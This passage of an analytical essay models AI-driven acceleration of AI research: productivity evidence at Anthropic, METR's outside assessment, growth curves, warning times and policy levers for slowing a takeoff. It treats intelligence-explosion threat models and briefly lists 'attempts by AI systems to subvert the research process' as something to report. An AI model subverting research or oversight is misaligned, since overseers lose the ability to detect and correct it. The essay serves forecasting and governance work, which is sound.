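The 6.5 comes from how the index rises with training compute, assuming that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains depended on larger training runs, so an algorithm might add less on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability stops rising until the company gets more compute. They add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies were scaling up, and that a company with fixed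 compute might look for different ones.

The fourfold productivity gain is probably too high, so the true product is probably lower. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points may have raised productivity by more. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold gain from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards. If productivity did double over fewer than about four and a half points, the latest gains would meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

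### From lines of code to research speed

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Newer models seem to speed programmers up, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the trial had become unreliable because certain developers and tasks were missing from it.

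Todd describes Anthropic's survey for Mythos Preview as informal and biased towards the heaviest users of AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Todd cites, estimates that the true gain in labour productivity was about 1.6-fold. Todd calculates that this would speed up overall AI progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain for its researchers would less than double the pace of progress.

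METR also criticised an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR considered the sample small, the answer options too coarse and the framing of the questions flawed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which understates AI's contribution rather than exaggerating it. METR objected that the report overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

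Counts of code don't rely on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

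Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has calculated how much more productive researchers would be if they produced eight times as much code. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and other work contribute equally to their results. If the amount of other work stays the same, they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The answer changes little if code is a poor substitute for other work, because researchers would then have moved their time away from coding. AI must therefore have sped up coding enormously to produce eight times as much, and researchers could have used the freed time for everything else.

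The gain shrinks again when computing is included. If labour has a weight of 0.55 in research and computing has the rest, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.8 times as fast. AI also tends to write longer code. In METR's trial, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.8 times as long, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and research speeds up only about 1.5-fold.

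Some of the extra code has little value, because people now make changes they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. A colleague of Kwa's thought that adjusting for longer and less useful code could reduce the eightfold rise to about 2.5-fold. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, before counting AI's help with other tasks.

The share of research that AI leads is closer to the measurement needed for the takeoff models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls the change over the past year a paradigm shift. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It also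 doesn't measure how much sooner the work was finished, and AI may have taken over the easiest quarter first.

### Narrow progress and growth spurts

AI could improve rapidly at AI research without improving as fast at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop. If the product of the three factors is above 1 for narrow capabilities, algorithms keep improving faster and faster. Broad capabilities also accelerate, but only if algorithmic gains continue to carry over to them.

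They might not carry over if, for example, AI needed data from the real world to learn a job. Coding, mathematics and algorithm design could then improve much faster than work that is harder to judge. Narrow progress could also make AI better at other tasks. An AI that was good only at optimising benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any task.

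Even within AI research, the feedback loop could rise above the threshold for a while and then fall below it, causing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, but no further improvement to it can make training more than twice as efficient. Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

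METR found some evidence of such limits when it let AI agents search for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and their returns fell much more slowly. The experiment covers a single, heavily optimised task, so AI may find more improvements in other kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of judgment about research decisions as evidence for acceleration. In that test, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

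### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They also saw the company's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

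METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That earlier period already includes about a year of reasoning models, so the faster progress that Epoch AI linked to those models cannot account for the whole doubling.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz points out that without the unreleased models, the scores could also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace.

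With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The doubling describes one company on one kind of task, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not carry over to more complex real-world work.

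METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR, which could see the company's data on computing, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Earlier in the year, Todd had thought that an unusually large training run might explain the rapid progress of Mythos Preview.

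Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still say which important evidence was missing, and it published its main conclusions freely. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so the full data would not necessarily settle the matter.

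In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. These figures corroborate the earlier ones only partly, at best, because the data again came from Anthropic.

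### Why a doubling can happen below the threshold

A doubling of speed shows that AI is contributing a great deal, but not that progress would keep accelerating by itself. Let m be the product of the three factors. If staff and computing go on growing at their old rates, and m stays constant below 1, the pace of progress eventually settles at

(pace without feedback) / (1 − m)

If m is 0.5, half the critical value, progress ends up twice as fast as it would be without feedback, and then stops accelerating. With the calibration's value of 0.56, it would end up about 2.3 times as fast. If staff and computing stopped growing, progress would slow down with either value.

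A feedback loop above the threshold would also produce a doubling, followed by a tripling and more. A single good tool could make everyone twice as productive too, without making the next tool any better. METR's estimate is an average over about a year, so it isn't enough on its own to distinguish these cases. That would require knowing how much the next gain in capability would add to research if everything else stayed the same.

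METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is some evidence against an early levelling off. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the assessment most relevant to the threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a naive extrapolation in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. Whether the acceleration will compound is what the doubling leaves open. (Anthropic's own policy threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI, is a different test, and Cotra thinks the company has already met it.)

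Companies could reduce the uncertainty without revealing their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how many technical advances come from AI. An easy first step would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

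### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

Few forecasters had expected such a large speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had been moving its forecasts earlier, but gradually. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding.

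*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) introduces a forecasting method that relies less on METR's time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. The method subtracts 1 from the speed-up that AI gives programmers and extrapolates the result, so a rise from 1.5-fold to twofold counts as one doubling, from 0.5 to 1. It made their forecasts only slightly earlier.

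The change after METR's assessment was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress substantially. Such a researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given such an AI only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

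The revision relies mainly on two of METR's numbers, the doubled pace and the 80 percent of that doubling that METR attributes to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which Lifland and colleagues place five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

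This is a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but it doesn't measure the feedback independently. Matching today's speed to a point in the scenario gives a reliable date only if the rest of the scenario's curve is right, including its assumption that AI's help with research keeps growing. The result also depends on METR's choice of data. Replacing the doubling with the 1.4-fold figure for all developers, and still attributing 80 percent of it to AI, gives a speed-up of only about 1.3.

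## How much warning each model gives

The AI Futures Project made its forecasts much earlier because of one assessment of about a year of progress at a single company. How early such evidence arrives depends on the growth curve. To compare the curves, suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, is 1 today and, with a fixed stock of chips, is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

### Three curves from one starting point

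| Time from start | Exponential | Hyperbola with p = 1.5 | Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.73 | 1.90 | 1.73 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| 18 months | 5.2 | 32 | 5.1 |
| 2 years | 9.0 | after the blowup | 8.5 |
| 4 years | 81 | after the blowup | 46 |
| 6 years | 729 | after the blowup | 89 |

The hyperbola passes 10 after about 1.2 years and 1,000 about six months later, three weeks before it blows up. The exponential takes 2.1 years to reach 10 and 6.3 to reach 1,000. The logistic curve reaches half its ceiling after about 4.1 years.

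After six months the hyperbola is 10 percent above the exponential, and the logistic curve is 0.2 percent below it. The 10 percent gap corresponds to about 0.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how capability responds to efficiency. That is less than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Real measurements are too rough to detect a gap of that size. METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before has a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models, and that most of the alternative analyses, which give a wider range, fit the data about equally well.

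Over its first six months, the hyperbola grows on average 1.17 times as fast as the exponential. An interval as wide in proportion as METR's narrower one would run from about 0.9 to 1.7, so it would not rule out a steady exponential. Over the first year the ratio is 1.45 and the interval runs from about 1.15 to 2.1, which just rules one out. By then the hyperbola is about three index points ahead. If training budgets were also quadrupling every year, the index would rise only 1.2 times as fast as on the exponential, and even a full year of data would not be enough to tell the two apart.

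A lead of three points is therefore about the smallest that could count as a reliable sign of acceleration. With that as the sign and a thousandfold rise in A as the level, the warning times are as follows, to the nearest half-month:

| Growth curve | Months until the sign | Months until a thousandfold rise | Warning time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, p = 2 | 7.5 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Hyperbola, p = 1.5 | 11.5 | 21 | 9.5 |
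| The same feedback in three-month cycles | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Hyperbola, p = 1.1 | 30 | 54.5 | 24.5 |

Stronger feedback is detectable sooner but leaves much less time after that. A minimum cycle length gives more warning because it stretches out the final months, when the continuous curve grows most. A steady exponential gives more than six years' notice to anyone who extends the present trend, so no special sign is needed.

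The sign shows that growth has been faster than exponential, but not how it will continue. As Ord showed, measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a blowup. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that near the borderline, small differences in the feedback have very large effects later, while measurements of AI capability are rough and noisy.

A ceiling is even harder to detect in advance. The logistic curve takes 3.8 years to fall three points below the exponential. By then it is at 40 percent of its ceiling and four months from its midpoint. Anyone who predicts a plateau much earlier is guessing, which helps explain why such forecasts have failed.

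### Crossing a threshold unnoticed

In a threshold model, the important change can happen well before any sign of it. If improvements feed back without delay and outside inputs stay fixed, Burtsev's equations imply that the growth rate g changes according to

dg/dt = σ(R − 1)g²

where R is the recursive reproduction number and σ is how quickly research gets harder. The growth rate falls while R is below 1 and rises once R is above 1, so growth is slowest at the moment of crossing.

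Suppose σ is 1, A again starts out tripling every year, and R starts at 0.8 and rises by 0.2 a year as AI becomes more useful to researchers.

| Event | Years from start |
|---|---|
| R passes 1, with A growing 2.7-fold a year | 1.0 |
| A is growing threefold a year again | 2.0 |
| A catches up with the steady exponential | 2.9 |
| A is three index points ahead of the exponential | 3.5 |
| A has risen a thousandfold | 4.0 |

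For nearly two years after the crossing, A is below the exponential. A forecaster watching only the capability curve might reasonably conclude that AI progress was running into diminishing returns. The sign of acceleration comes two and a half years after the crossing, about seven months before the thousandfold rise.

The assumed rise in R determines all these dates, so they are not a forecast. A delay between an improvement and its effect on research would make the sign appear even later. Growing budgets could hide the initial slowdown.

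Burtsev concludes that the regime cannot be determined from the slope of a benchmark curve, and proposes measuring whether each gain in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next. In the example, that measurement would have shown R rising from the first day.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warnings of a different kind, which Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed in the 2009 paper "Early-warning signals for critical transitions". After a disturbance, a system close to a tipping point returns to its usual state more slowly than one far from it, because the forces that restore it have almost vanished. As a result, measurements taken at regular intervals each resemble the previous one more closely, and they swing more widely around their average.

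Burtsev's equation for a laboratory's lead has the same property, because a lead shrinks more slowly as R approaches the threshold of 1 from below. If the cost of tasks falls by two-thirds each year, σ is 1 and the delay is half a year, a lead halves in less than eight months without feedback, in about 20 months when R is 0.5, and in nine and a half years when R is 0.9.

The warning therefore exists in theory, but it would take too long to observe. The method works when conditions change slowly compared with the time a system takes to recover. If R rises by 0.2 a year, it goes from 0.9 to 1 in six months, long before anyone could see that a lead was taking a decade to halve.

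The method also needs many regular measurements around a stable state. AI progress has no stable state, so an analyst would first have to subtract a trend, and the result would depend on the trend chosen. There are also few data points. If two laboratories were compared every six months, the correlation between successive leads would be about 0.81 with R at 0.5 and 0.96 with R at 0.9. With 14 comparisons over seven years, the standard error of the lower correlation would be about 0.16, as large as the difference between the two correlations. Errors in the capability scores would make them even harder to distinguish.

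False alarms would be common. Laboratories that released fewer but larger models would produce bigger swings in the record even if R had not changed. A lead could also last longer because a company had stopped publishing its methods or had raised more money than its rivals. Some fast transitions would give no such warning, including a jump caused by a single large discovery and a hyperbola with a constant p above 1, which has no threshold left to approach.

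Better data would have to come from inside a company. The company could give one research group early access to an improved model, then record how long the group stayed ahead after everyone else got it. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the advantage was lasting longer. The groups would have to be similar and could not share results during the test, and a company in a hurry might not accept these conditions.

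### Christiano's test for slow takeoff

Christiano's test for slow takeoff uses world output instead of AI capability. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. AI Impacts notes that the same ratio applies at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The test is meant to show whether the world economy will already be changing visibly before growth becomes extreme.

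Slow, in this sense, does not exclude a blowup. If output follows dY/dt = kY^p, each doubling takes 2^(p−1) times as long as the next. When p is 2, the doubling before a one-year doubling takes two years, and when p is 3, it takes four. A smooth hyperbola therefore passes the test whenever p is at most 3. The time between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling is

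(4 − 2^(p−1)) / (2^(p−1) − 1) years

which is about six years for p = 1.5, two years for p = 2 and nothing for p = 3. With Roodman's estimate of 1.55 for the historical record, it is about five and a half years. A model that ends in infinity can thus give governments several years of unmistakable economic warning.

Another jump between growth modes, like those Hanson describes, would probably fail the test. Suppose the growth rate rises 150-fold at a steady proportional pace over three and three-quarter years, a quarter of the present fifteen-year doubling time. Output would rise by only about 40 percent in the four years before the first one-year doubling began.

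AI could also fail the test without any change in its own growth rate. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that gradual technical progress might barely affect output until AI is close to superintelligent. In a simple calculation from the post's discussion, AI is a perfect substitute for people and total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces as much as all humans. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to that level, which, together with a little ordinary growth, has already doubled total output.

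The test fails when growth is faster. If AI output grows fivefold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces a third as much as people do, so AI has raised total output by only a third. At eightfold a year, it has raised it by only a sixth. A comment under the same post, apparently by Christiano, raises the estimated chance of a takeoff that is fast by this test from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

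The revenue of AI companies gives a rough idea of current growth. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. If AI output kept growing eightfold a year until it rivalled human output, the world would fail Christiano's test by a wide margin. But revenue is still small compared with the world economy, and such growth may not last.

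Growth in the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic also appears to be accelerating, but this may be an effect of adding the two together. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increases, the total grows at a faster rate even if each company's growth rate stays the same. The same effect can arise in any measure that adds a slow-growing part to a fast-growing one.

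### Why output data could miss a software acceleration

An acceleration confined to AI software might not show up in output statistics. National accounts generally value a company's in-house research at cost, and if the company keeps the same chips and staff, that cost is the same whether A rises threefold in a year or a thousandfold. The gain would appear only when the company sold better products or other businesses used them to produce more.

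That takes time, and the company might also prefer to use its best models for research rather than sell access to them. On the hyperbola with p = 1.5, A goes from 10 to 1,000 in about six months. Statisticians would publish two sets of quarterly accounts for that period, the second after it had ended. Factories, hospitals and building sites would need even longer to change how they work.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to Christiano's test for using output growth as a proxy for takeoff speed. The objection is strongest for the software loop, because people could lose the ability to influence what happens next before output had risen by an unusual amount. Output is a much better guide for takeoffs that depend on chip factories and robots, because the physical investment has to come first and is hard to miss.

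### What to watch for

Each of the main models has its own characteristic evidence, but every item has other possible causes.

| Observation | Model it favours | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times keep shrinking | Superexponential growth, with or without a blowup | A single change of pace, or a fast-growing part taking over the total |
| Development cycles keep shrinking too | A blowup, or a long stretch that resembles one | Companies releasing smaller updates more often |
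| Each capability point speeds up research more than the last | Feedback nearing or past the threshold | Staff learning to use the tools, or inflated survey answers |
| Growth slows through several generations of models | A logistic curve | A shortage of chips, tests that have become too easy, or feedback still below the threshold |

Distinguishing continuing acceleration from a single change of pace requires several doublings, each shorter than the last. Companies' unreleased models can show some of these doublings before public models do. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

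Any apparent slowing needs careful checking because the tests are becoming less useful for measuring progress. According to Bot Mutiny, METR notes that more and more of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are close to their maximum scores.

The research response is the most direct evidence of feedback, and it should change before the overall pace does. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. AI progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so AI must have made algorithmic progress perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find more quickly when progress is faster, so Cotra suggests that researchers are now working about ten times as fast.

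On the same assumptions, AI that doubled the speed of researchers would raise the overall pace by only 20 to 30 percent. An index as noisy as Anthropic's could easily fail to show that increase. By the time the overall pace has clearly doubled, AI will already have greatly changed the work inside the company.

The earlier signal is also the less reliable one. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence, and that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's acceleration. The October survey may not be comparable with the one in April, because different people may have answered about different kinds of work. If they are comparable, the increase from fourfold in April to twelvefold in October would suggest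 a rising response. Comparing that response with the 15 percent per index point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated would require controlled measurements of research output for several successive models.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose some measures that do not depend on staff opinions, including the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to computing and other capital. They recommend reading several measures together because none tracks automation perfectly. For example, a rising capital share could mean that AI is replacing researchers, or just that a company has bought more chips for experiments.

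### From signal to response

A visible signal is of little use until someone with the power to act recognises it, and acting takes further time. Anthropic's case in 2026 suggests that recognition can take months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. METR published this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later.

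The August risk report came in between. Its public version put the acceleration below a factor of two, while the private version called a higher figure plausible. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that a figure of roughly two would have been more informative. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its separate threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. On 10 November it said it had met that threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

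A sixteen-week delay is slightly longer than the entire warning time on the hyperbola with p = 2. With p = 1.5, it would use up more than a third of the nine and a half months of warning. Outsiders have even less time, because they usually learn about an AI model when it goes on sale, and the company's researchers may have been using it for some time by then.

Responding to a takeoff could take longer than recognizing it. Chan and colleagues point out that people already need years to understand a new technology and develop suitable rules, and that AI may speed up its own progress without speeding up the institutions that make those rules. A government in a hurry might adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. But rapid progress could also focus political attention, and better AI forecasting could help governments prepare.

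Companies and governments could save time by deciding in advance what they would do at a given reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that companies that publish measures of research automation have not said what values would lead them to limit it. Without an agreed threshold, people would start debating whether a reading is high enough to act on only after they see it, and on the faster curves the warning time could run out before they decide. Some proposed measures also necessarily come late, such as reviews of how long flawed AI work went unnoticed, which can begin only after someone has found the flaws.

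## Which policy levers each model favours

A measure that a company or government plans in advance may prevent a blowup in one model but only delay the benefits of AI in another. How much time it gains also depends on when it takes effect.

### The arithmetic of slowing down

In the hyperbolic model, halving the constant k doubles the time left before the blowup. This adds four years if four years remain, but only three months if three months remain.

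Most of the gain also comes while AI is still relatively weak. Suppose p is 1.5 and algorithmic efficiency, A, starts out tripling every year. Halving k from the start adds about 15 months to the time A takes to reach ten times its initial level, but only six months to the time it takes to go from there to a thousand times its initial level. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* criticises constant cuts in research for this reason, arguing that extra time is worth most late in a takeoff, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

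On a logistic curve, halving the growth rate k doubles the time to the midpoint, for example from 16 months to 32, but the curve still levels off at the same ceiling K.

In the threshold model, slowing research gives more time but does not change the regime. In the earlier example with a recursive reproduction number, R, of 1.2, a laboratory's lead doubled every 5.2 years. At half the pace of progress, the lead would double every 8.3 years, but R would still be 1.2.

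A complete pause delays the blowup by the length of the pause, or by less if companies keep buying chips. Suppose the number of research chips quadruples every year, λ is 0.6, and a blowup is about nine months away. After a one-year pause, the larger stock of chips would lead to a blowup within four and a half months, a delay of less than eight months. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave so much computing power unused that takeoff would be very fast if the agreement collapsed.

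### Computing power and chip research

The effect of restricting chips on a feedback loop that runs through software depends on how fast the loop is already running, though people often say the effect would be small. The table shows the time to a blowup if AI does all software research, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that p is 1.1.

| Pace when AI takes over | Research chips quadruple every year | Number of chips frozen |
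|---|---|---|
| A tripling every year | 2.6 years | 9.1 years |
| Ten times faster | 8 months | 11 months |

The same freeze gains six and a half years in one case and less than three months in the other.

A freeze has a much larger effect if experiments limit research. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, p is then 0.7 instead of 1.1, so there is no blowup, and A's growth slows from threefold to 1.6-fold a year within four years.

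Governments could also limit how companies use the chips they have. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could be required to spend 70 percent of their computing on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 percent for capabilities research. It assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the computing would, so the effective total is 10 percent. If capabilities research used half of the computing before, this would be a fivefold cut, and with λ at 0.6 it would slow research 2.6-fold. But if a company's total computing quadrupled every year, that growth would offset the cut in about 14 months. The project therefore wants auditors to measure capabilities so that the government can adjust the percentages.

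*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog post by felipecalerof, combines a hard cap on a company's research computing with a progressive tax below the cap. The cap is for dangers that could arise suddenly, and the tax is for those that grow smoothly with capability. A tax would work reasonably well if progress followed a logistic curve or a slow exponential. On a steep hyperbola, companies might gain so much from a few more weeks of research that they would pay the tax rather than slow down.

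Restricting AI's role in chip research matters only if chips are part of the feedback loop. In the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, fully automated software research already brings the feedback to the critical value of 1, so almost any AI contribution to chip research makes growth explosive. If software ideas get harder to find faster than they assume (βS = 1.5), AI could do up to about 7 percent of chip research before growth became explosive. No regulator could enforce such a low limit, and if research tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automating a few percent of them would have little effect.

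Spending on chips is a more practical target. It is part of the feedback in their model too, and new factories are easy to see.

### AI's share of AI research

Limiting how much of the research AI does can lower p itself. If AI does a fixed share f of the tasks in software research and a constant number of people do the rest, p is 1 + fλ − β. There is no blowup if f is at most 1/r, where r is the returns to research. At an r of 1.2, AI could do up to 83 percent of the research. At 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, it could do only 53 percent. If r is below 1, no limit is needed. Estimates of r are too uncertain to choose a safe share with confidence.

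The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies use AI models for AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule lengthens the feedback delay and does not require knowing r. In the delayed model of Li, Gao and colleagues, any fixed delay removes the blowup. With r at 1.39, raising the delay from three months to a year lengthens the eventual doubling time of log A from about six months to about two years.

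The rule would barely slow progress if AI contributed little to research, so the project points out that people who doubt a fast takeoff might accept it. The public would also get new models before companies could use them for research. Enforcement would be harder, because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Growth could also still be superexponential under the rule, because nine-month-old models may eventually be able to do all of the research.

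### Development cycles and speed limits

A minimum length for development cycles rules out a finite-time blowup, and in the threshold model it limits how fast a lead can grow. If R is 1.2, adding a nine-month waiting period to a half-year delay raises the shortest possible doubling time of a lead from 1.9 years to 4.8 without changing R.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists possible restrictions, including limits on the monthly increase in capability, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement. Limiting the growth of A to 20 percent a month would still allow nearly ninefold growth a year. A thousandfold rise would take more than three years, compared with 21 months on the hyperbola with p = 1.5. The limit has no effect when growth is already slower than 20 percent a month, as it is on most of a logistic curve.

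This requires measuring the monthly increase, which is difficult, whereas a waiting period requires only knowing when training ended. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic had a wide margin of error even with a year of data, and Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Sharing between laboratories

Wider sharing makes it harder for one laboratory to pull far ahead, but it can push the whole field's reproduction number above 1. In the earlier example of two laboratories with a joint reproduction number of 1.1, cutting the transfers between them by more than a quarter would bring that number below 1. The cut would also make it easier for one laboratory to keep a lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy group, warns that a large gap between a company's internal models and public ones could concentrate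 power in that company.

The same conflict affects rules on transparency. The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish their safety research, partly because a company has little reason to disguise capabilities research as safety research if its competitors also get the results. Any useful ideas in the published research would then spread to everyone. IFP asks companies to publish more of the science behind AI progress, such as how capability rises with the scale of reinforcement learning, and argues that the leading companies probably know most of it already. Anthropic was more cautious when it redacted METR's evidence.

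No one has measured these transfers between real laboratories, so there is too little evidence to justify restricting publication in general. Companies can, however, share measurements without sharing methods. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. They suggest starting with how computing is divided between uses, capital's share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by AI systems to subvert the research process.

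### Society's capacity to adapt

None of the growth equations includes society's capacity to adapt. Improving that capacity reduces the time people need to respond rather than increasing the time they have. If a government cuts the time it takes to recognise and act on a warning from sixteen weeks to four, it gains twelve weeks on every curve. Halving k when three months remain before a blowup gains about as much time.

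IFP recommends investing in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. It also wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, which would place staff inside the leading companies.

### The levers compared

| Lever | Software hyperbola | Chips and the economy | Development cycles | Threshold model | Logistic curve |
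|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth of computing | Later blowup | Can prevent a blowup | Smaller gain per cycle | Slower pace, same R | Later plateau |
| Less AI in chip research | No effect | Can prevent a blowup | Slower chip improvements | Lower R if chips are in the loop | Later plateau |
| Less AI in software research | Can prevent a blowup | Can prevent a blowup | Longer cycles | Lower R | Later plateau |
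| A minimum cycle length | No blowup | No blowup | Lower top speed | Slower amplification, same R | Later plateau, if it binds |
| Less sharing | Later blowup | Later blowup | Smaller gain per cycle | Lower R for the network | Later plateau |
| Better capacity to adapt | Growth unchanged | Growth unchanged | Growth unchanged | Growth unchanged | Growth unchanged |

Some of these entries depend on further assumptions. In Burtsev's model, a chip shortage would also lower R if it kept AI from contributing to research. On a logistic curve, slower growth of computing lowers the plateau itself if computing determines its height.

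### Anthropic's threshold

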